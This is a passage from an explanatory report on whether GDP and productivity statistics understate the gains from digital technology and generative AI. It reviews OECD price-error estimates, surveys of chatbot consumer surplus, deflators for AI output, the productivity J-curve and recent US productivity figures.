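| Platforms such as Airbnb and Uber | Occasional work, and private cars used for business | Counting Uber cars as investment adds from 0.01% (France) to 0.05% (UK) to investment in 2015 |
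| Self-service | Work that customers do themselves, such as online check-in | No effect on GDP in current prices; real output may miss changes in quality |
| Free products | Content such as Wikipedia | The advertising Wikipedia could have sold is worth less than 0.01% of world GDP |
| Intellectual property across borders | Assets that firms move between countries | Scale unknown |
| Prices | Quality gains in ICT and communication services | About 0.2 points of GDP growth a year in most countries, 0.4 in Belgium |

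Airbnb matters less than it might seem because GDP already includes an estimated rent for homes that people own and live in. Durand, the OECD's chief statistician, made this point in an earlier presentation, *Measuring GDP in a Digitalised Economy* (2016), and added that GDP also includes platforms' fees and commissions.

Prices are the only area where the OECD found an effect worth worrying about. National statisticians disagree on how to handle them. In a survey of 29 countries, 16 treated the difference between a product's online and shop price as a difference in price, and nine as a difference in quality. The estimated error of 0.2 points for 2010–15 is about a sixth of the average slowdown of 1.2 points in the countries Syverson compared, but it includes any error that existed before the slowdown began.

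The gap in the evidence concerns intellectual property. When a multinational moves a patent to another country for tax reasons, the income from it moves too, as Ireland's extraordinary GDP growth in 2015 showed. Ahmad and colleagues said that cross-border transactions and consumer prices needed more work. They also cautioned that their exercise was retrospective and that the distortions could grow as digital transactions increased.

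### Later estimates

Reinsdorf and Paul Schreyer of the OECD examined consumer prices in *Measuring Consumer Inflation in a Digital Economy* (2019). For each group of products, they assumed the largest error they thought plausible and multiplied it by the group's share of household spending, averaged over 34 countries.

| Products | Assumed error (points a year) | Share of spending, 2005 | Share of spending, 2015 | Effect on inflation, 2015 shares |
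|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication services | 10 | 2.71% | 2.38% | −0.24 |
| Computers, phones and similar goods | 5 | 0.79% | 0.99% | −0.05 |
| Goods with some digital features, such as cars | 2 | 7.38% | 6.16% | −0.12 |
| Products that digital ones largely replaced | 5 | 2.36% | 0.98% | −0.05 |
| Products that digital ones partly replaced | 1 | 5.79% | 6.06% | −0.06 |
| Products with better choice online | 0.3 | 16.83% | 15.55% | −0.05 |

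The total error in consumer prices is 0.57 points a year with 2015 spending and 0.68 with 2005 spending. Reinsdorf and Schreyer (2017) had estimated slightly more than 0.4 in a draft of the same paper, and almost all of the increase came from a larger allowance for overlooked quality. Household consumption is somewhat more than 60% of GDP in OECD countries, so an error of 0.57 points means roughly 0.35 points of GDP growth, which is substantial. But the same product errors add up to slightly less with 2015 spending, because households spent a smaller share of their money on the affected products. Reinsdorf and Schreyer concluded that more than half the productivity slowdown would remain even if only the later period were corrected.

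They called these figures upper bounds, but the one for communication services may be too low. British researchers had found that the price of transmitting data fell by 8% a year if they treated texts, calls and other uses as separate products, and by 35% if they treated all data alike. They thought the true rate was between the two. The official index fell by 0.4%. If the error were 20 percentage points instead of 10, the effect of communication services would double to 0.48.

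Reinsdorf and Schreyer also checked how large a lasting error could be. The median American household earned $5,400 in 1959, or $34,636 in 2016 prices. If official inflation had been 2 points a year too high throughout, that income would have been worth only $11,077 in 2016 prices, well below the 2016 poverty line of $15,569 for a household of two. They didn't regard this as hard evidence, but it makes a very large lasting error difficult to believe.

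The estimate that most changes the result of the Brookings paper, which Byrne co-wrote, comes from Byrne and Corrado's *Accounting for Innovations in Consumer Digital Services* (2021). They valued free services through the devices and connections that people use to reach them. GDP counts a phone only when somebody buys it. Byrne and Corrado treated it as capital that provides services for years, much as GDP treats a home, and adjusted those services for how many hours people use it. For subscriptions, they calculated the price by dividing what households paid by the volume of service received, such as the amount of data, so the price halves if a household pays the same fee and streams twice as much video of the same quality.

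On this basis, digital services added 0.6 percentage points a year to American GDP growth in 2007–17. The slowdown in GDP growth after 2007 becomes 0.3 points smaller and the slowdown in business productivity about 0.2 points smaller. The business figure is lower because part of the gain comes from devices in people's homes.

Whether heavier use should count as a price cut is debatable. Reinsdorf and Schreyer observed that statisticians don't lower the measured price of a car when its owner drives it more. The case for counting it is stronger for networks, whose operators deliver more data for the same fee, than for a phone whose owner looks at it for longer.

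Accepting the estimate in full would roughly cancel the Brookings study's other corrections. The study's corrections widened the business productivity slowdown by 0.13 points in total, after subtracting 0.03 points for better internet access. If the study subtracted 0.2 points instead, its corrections would narrow the slowdown by about 0.04 points. This result is approximate because the two studies divide the period at different years, but it leaves the slowdown close to the 1.8 points in the official figures.

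## Whether GDP will understate the effects of AI

Generative AI has revived the argument that official statistics miss the gains from digital technology. People who predict that GDP will understate AI's effects may mean that GDP leaves out what consumers gain from cheap or free chatbots, that deflators miss how fast AI is improving and getting cheaper, or that firms are building up knowledge and new ways of working that the accounts record only as costs. In the third case, measured productivity would be too low now and too high later. Each claim needs its own evidence, but people often cite evidence for one in support of another.

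### What chatbots are worth to their users

GDP excludes consumer surplus by definition, so the open question is how large the surplus is. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, measured it with a choice experiment like the earlier ones on Facebook. They asked American users of AI about giving up all such tools for a month, and drew each person's sum at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse each sum traces out a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value of a month's access. In March 2026 that average was $124.50. With 115.3 million users, the surplus for a year comes to:

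$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion

The same calculation for July 2025 gives $116 billion. *What is generative AI worth?*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab web page that updates the estimates as part of the GDP-B project, puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. The year's increase of $67 billion is about 0.2% of a $30 trillion economy, well below the 0.63 percentage points a year that the GDP-B researchers estimated for improvements in smartphones.

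The surplus did grow by 58% in a year, however, and would soon be large if it kept growing at that rate. The table, which is an illustration rather than a forecast, shows this growth with GDP held at $30 trillion.

| Year to July | Surplus at end of year | Increase over the year | Increase as share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $183 billion | $67 billion | 0.2% |
| 2027 | $289 billion | $106 billion | 0.4% |
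| 2028 | $457 billion | $168 billion | 0.6% |
| 2029 | $722 billion | $265 billion | 0.9% |
| 2030 | $1,141 billion | $419 billion | 1.4% |
| 2031 | $1,802 billion | $661 billion | 2.2% |

By 2030 the yearly omission would be nearly as large as the productivity slowdown after 2004. But more than half of American adults already used generative AI by late 2025, so the number of users cannot double. Most of the growth would have to come from people valuing the tools more, but the average valuation fell slightly between March and July 2026. The surplus still rose by 6% in those four months, an annual rate of about 20%. At that rate, the next year's increase would be about $36 billion, or 0.1% of GDP.

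The survey also caps the value of each person's access at $500 a month. If all 206 million Americans aged 18 to 64 used AI and refused $500 to give it up for a month, the total would be $1.24 trillion a year. The figures in the table pass that total in 2031.

A small group of users accounts for much of the total. The median user in March 2026 would have given up AI for about $11 a month, while 12% refused even $500. Those 12% contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average. Some of them may value AI at far more than $500, which would make the estimate too low. Others may have refused because the question was hypothetical and they gave up no real money by refusing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that hypothetical answers are a problem, but argue that any bias probably affects every survey, so the change over time is more reliable than the level.

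Almost half of the respondents also used AI for work. If an accountant values a chatbot because it helps her finish more tax returns, GDP already counts the extra returns. So part of the $183 billion may not be missing from GDP. The rest is a gain in welfare that does not affect how much firms produce per hour, which was also Hall's objection to the earlier estimates.

### Falling prices and rising quality

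The second claim is about output that people do pay for. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to measure it. Korinek and McKelvey converted the electricity used by American data centres into hours of AI chip use, then multiplied those hours by the price of renting a chip. This gave $37 billion of AI computing in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. They assumed that half of this computing went into training (building and improving models) and half into inference (running models for users). They then added a 50% markup on inference for what AI companies charge above the cost of computing, and subtracted the cost of electricity and labour. The result for 2025 is about $250 billion, which is similar to the revenue of American passenger airlines and about 0.8% of GDP.

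To build the deflator, they grouped models by their scores on standard tests and followed the cheapest model in each group on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. The price of a given amount of text fell by 97% a year. Answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the effective price fell by about 94%, and a dollar bought 16 times as much as a year earlier. For training, they used an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two-thirds a year. By these measures, the real output of the AI sector grew by about 2,600% in 2024 and again in 2025, while its value in dollars grew by 145% a year.

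A sector's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of the economy times its logarithmic growth. In 2025 the AI sector's real output was 27.6 times what it had been in 2024, so:

0.84% × ln 27.6 ≈ 0.84% × 3.3 ≈ 2.8 percentage points

This assumes that all AI output is final output and that the price index is right. Korinek and McKelvey give upper bounds of 2 points for 2024 and 4 points for 2025. The higher figure for 2025 probably reflects the choice of index formula. At 2024 prices, the AI output of 2025 is worth 27.6 × $102 billion, or $2.8 trillion, and the increase adds 9% to GDP. At 2025 prices, the AI output of 2024 is worth $9 billion, and the increase adds 0.8%. American statisticians use a Fisher index, the geometric mean of the two, which gives a little under 5%, including the growth that GDP already records.

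The figures range from 0.8% to 9%, which is a reason to distrust all of them. Nobody would have bought $2.8 trillion of AI at 2024 prices. Customers used so much more because it had become cheap, and many of the additional uses were probably worth little to them. The economics blog Conversable Economist makes a related point about quality, that beyond some level more speed and power may be worth less and less to the user. A firm that uses a model to sort its email gains little when the model becomes better at mathematics, but an index based on test scores may count the improvement in full.

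#### How much of it is final output

Much of what AI companies sell is an intermediate input. When a law firm drafts contracts with a chatbot, GDP counts the contracts. If statisticians found that the chatbot had improved more than they thought, they would raise the AI company's real output and lower the law firm's real value added by the same amount.

Only errors in measuring final output change GDP, and the amounts involved there are smaller. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that consumers worldwide spent $14.2 billion on generative AI in 2025, which is less than 0.05% of American GDP. If all of that spending were American and statisticians missed the entire 94% fall in price, they would understate growth by about 0.13 percentage points. Training matters more, because national accounts treat research and development as investment, which is part of final output. Training came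 to $110 billion in 2025, or 0.37% of GDP. If the deflator missed the entire threefold gain in training efficiency, measured growth would be about 0.4 percentage points too low.

Together these come to about half a point a year, before counting AI services sold to foreign firms. An error that size would exceed any single correction Byrne and colleagues made for the years before or after 2004. But the estimate rests on a guess about how companies divide their computing, and on the assumption that tripling efficiency triples the value of the research. Correcting it, like other corrections to investment goods, would also have little effect on TFP in the long run.

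Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that software prices have risen, possibly in part because sellers have added AI features. Statisticians who overlook an added AI assistant will record the higher price as inflation, as did those who overlooked the better camera lens.

Korinek and McKelvey accept the conclusions of Syverson and of Byrne and colleagues about the earlier slowdown, and do not claim that errors in measuring AI are now large enough to matter much for headline GDP. They argue that these errors could become much larger in future. Better chips and free websites helped people to work or enjoy themselves, so human time limited the gains. AI may replace human labour, which would weaken that limit.

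This is a good reason to collect better data, but it does not show that GDP will miss the gains from AI. If AI did the work of accountants and engineers, firms would sell more accounts and designs, and GDP would count them as it does now. Korinek and McKelvey expect that AI prices might then fall more slowly and that growth could appear quite suddenly in the official figures. The risk of a lasting error is greatest in services such as health care and education, where statisticians already struggle to measure output.

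#### Estimates from the Bureau of Economic Analysis

The Bureau of Economic Analysis includes AI products in GDP under broader headings such as software, research and semiconductors, but has no separate entry for AI. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, therefore looked for AI's effects indirectly. They compared growth before and after 2021 in the quarter of sectors where the largest share of firms used AI, including information and professional services, with growth in other sectors.

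Productivity improved more in the sectors that used AI most. Their TFP grew about 2 percentage points a year faster, according to the website New Space Economy's summary of the Bureau's work. The website also reports that, in a second paper by Highfill and Samuels from April 2026, prices in these sectors rose about 2.3 points a year more slowly than elsewhere. If AI caused both changes, official statistics already include some of its benefits.

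AI is unlikely to have caused much of either, because the data end in 2023 and only 5.2% of firms used AI in 2022. If firms that used AI produced 10% of an AI-intensive sector's output, their annual TFP growth would have had to be 20 percentage points higher to raise the sector's by 2 points. Highfill and Samuels also found weaker results for productivity when they classified sectors by their use of AI in 2018 instead of 2022, so something else that changed after the pandemic may explain much of the difference.

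They also point out that mistakes in measuring AI distort the total factor productivity (TFP) figures for individual industries. If statisticians underestimate the AI services that a bank buys, the bank seems more productive than it is, and its supplier seems less productive. The two errors largely cancel in the national total, but they make it harder to tell which industries AI is helping.

### The productivity J-curve

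Brynjolfsson and Syverson took different views of the slowdown, but they set out the third claim together, with Daniel Rock, in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A major technology such as electricity or the computer brings gains only after firms have retrained staff, redesigned their work and developed new products. Much of this work is intangible investment, which GDP mostly treats as a running cost.

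A hypothetical firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of output a year. In the first year of a new technology, ten of them stop their usual work and redesign how the firm operates. Sales fall to $9 million, and recorded productivity falls by 10%. But the ten have produced an asset worth about $1 million, so true output is still $10 million. The next year they return to their usual jobs, and the better methods raise sales to $10.2 million. Recorded productivity rises by 13.3%, but true productivity rises by only 2%. Statisticians will also credit that 2% to TFP, although it is the return on an asset they never counted.

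Recorded TFP growth across an economy is too low while unmeasured investment is rising quickly, because the accounts leave out a growing part of output. It becomes too high once that investment levels off and firms are using the capital they have built up, so a graph of the error dips and then rises, like the letter J.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied the method to intangible investment related to computers and software. They estimated that true TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. They also found that the effects of AI were small at that time but growing.

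These numbers are compatible with Syverson's finding that the slowdown was real. The gap between true and official TFP widened by about 0.3% a year after 2004, so official growth was too low by that amount. But if more than about 3 points of the original 11.3 built up during the boom, official growth was understated at least as much then, and correcting it would not make the slowdown any smaller. Byrne and colleagues' correction for intangibles raised growth before 2004 but not after, which makes the slowdown larger. Syverson's 2017 article was mainly about the value that consumers get from digital products, while the J-curve is about capital that firms build for themselves. If that capital is useful, it eventually produces output that GDP counts.

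Official statistics could substantially understate GDP growth from AI. According to Korinek and McKelvey, spending on AI computing rose by $129 billion in 2025, or 0.4% of GDP. If firms' unmeasured spending on reorganisation and training had risen by the same amount, official growth would have been 0.4 percentage points too low. The actual ratio between the two increases is unknown, and the error would change in proportion to it. Once the unmeasured spending stopped rising, official growth would no longer be too low, though the level of GDP still would be.

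Brookings' *Counting AI* makes the broadest case for underestimation. It lists assets that firms build and mostly record as expenses, including specialised datasets, collections of prompts and systems for testing models. Like Feldstein, it criticises valuing improvements at cost, which would miss the gain if a cheap round of fine-tuning doubled what a model can do. It also objects to Syverson's calculation for the digital industries, because much of the innovation with generative AI is happening elsewhere. This is a fair criticism of applying the calculation to AI, since each industry would need less extreme growth if the unmeasured gains were spread across more of them, but it isn't evidence that the gains exist.

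The article is unusual in discussing costs that GDP also leaves out. AI makes hacking easier and exposes firms to new kinds of attack. People lose privacy, and writers and artists may lose income to models trained on their work. The article cites research in which companies with many unresolved security weaknesses returned 0.33% a month less to shareholders than more secure ones. It doesn't estimate the total benefits or the total costs, so it doesn't show how much GDP leaves out on net.

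Brookings's main proposal is an index of how much each industry uses AI, based on AI companies' own records. It suggests that if the index showed heavy use while productivity growth stayed low, GDP might be missing the benefits. But the same result could equally mean that AI was saving people less time than they thought. Syverson's failure to find a link between broadband use and the productivity slowdown is another reason not to treat use as a measure of hidden output.

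### Recent productivity growth

The recovery in American productivity growth began before AI could have had much effect. Output per hour in nonfarm business was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annualised rate of 3.6% for that quarter alone, but single quarters vary a lot. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of average growth over the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, largely because it had found that people worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had thought. That 0.2-point revision is as large as the yearly gain in consumer surplus from chatbots.

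Economists credit AI with little of this growth. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent improvement probably has earlier causes. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, made a rough estimate that AI might have added half a percentage point in total since 2019, in an interview published in Feng's *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?* (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. At the average growth rate he gave, 2.1% a year, productivity rose by about 14% over that period, so AI would account for about 4% of the increase.

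Others doubt that underlying productivity has improved much. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of using workers and machines more intensively. On that measure, labour productivity grew by only 0.2% in the year to the end of 2025. Goldman Sachs economists had argued in 2016 that the statistics were missing software improvements. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reported that the bank found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, though it did find gains of about 30% in two specific uses.

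Surveys of firms are consistent with the J-curve but do not prove it. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that executives reported larger productivity gains from AI than their firms' measured results showed. The executives may be noticing benefits that have yet to reach sales, or they may be too optimistic. Furman said some firms were on the downward part of the curve because they had hired people to work out how to use AI but had not yet increased their output. He said most firms had not adopted AI on a large scale, and perhaps 10% had made big gains.

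Baily, Byrne and colleagues, including a co-author and a discussant of the 2016 Brookings study, expect generative AI to raise productivity, but warn that economies have usually been slow to absorb such technologies. Furman forecasts that labour productivity growth will rise from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%. That would reverse two-thirds of the slowdown after 2004, and he expects it to show up in the ordinary productivity figures.
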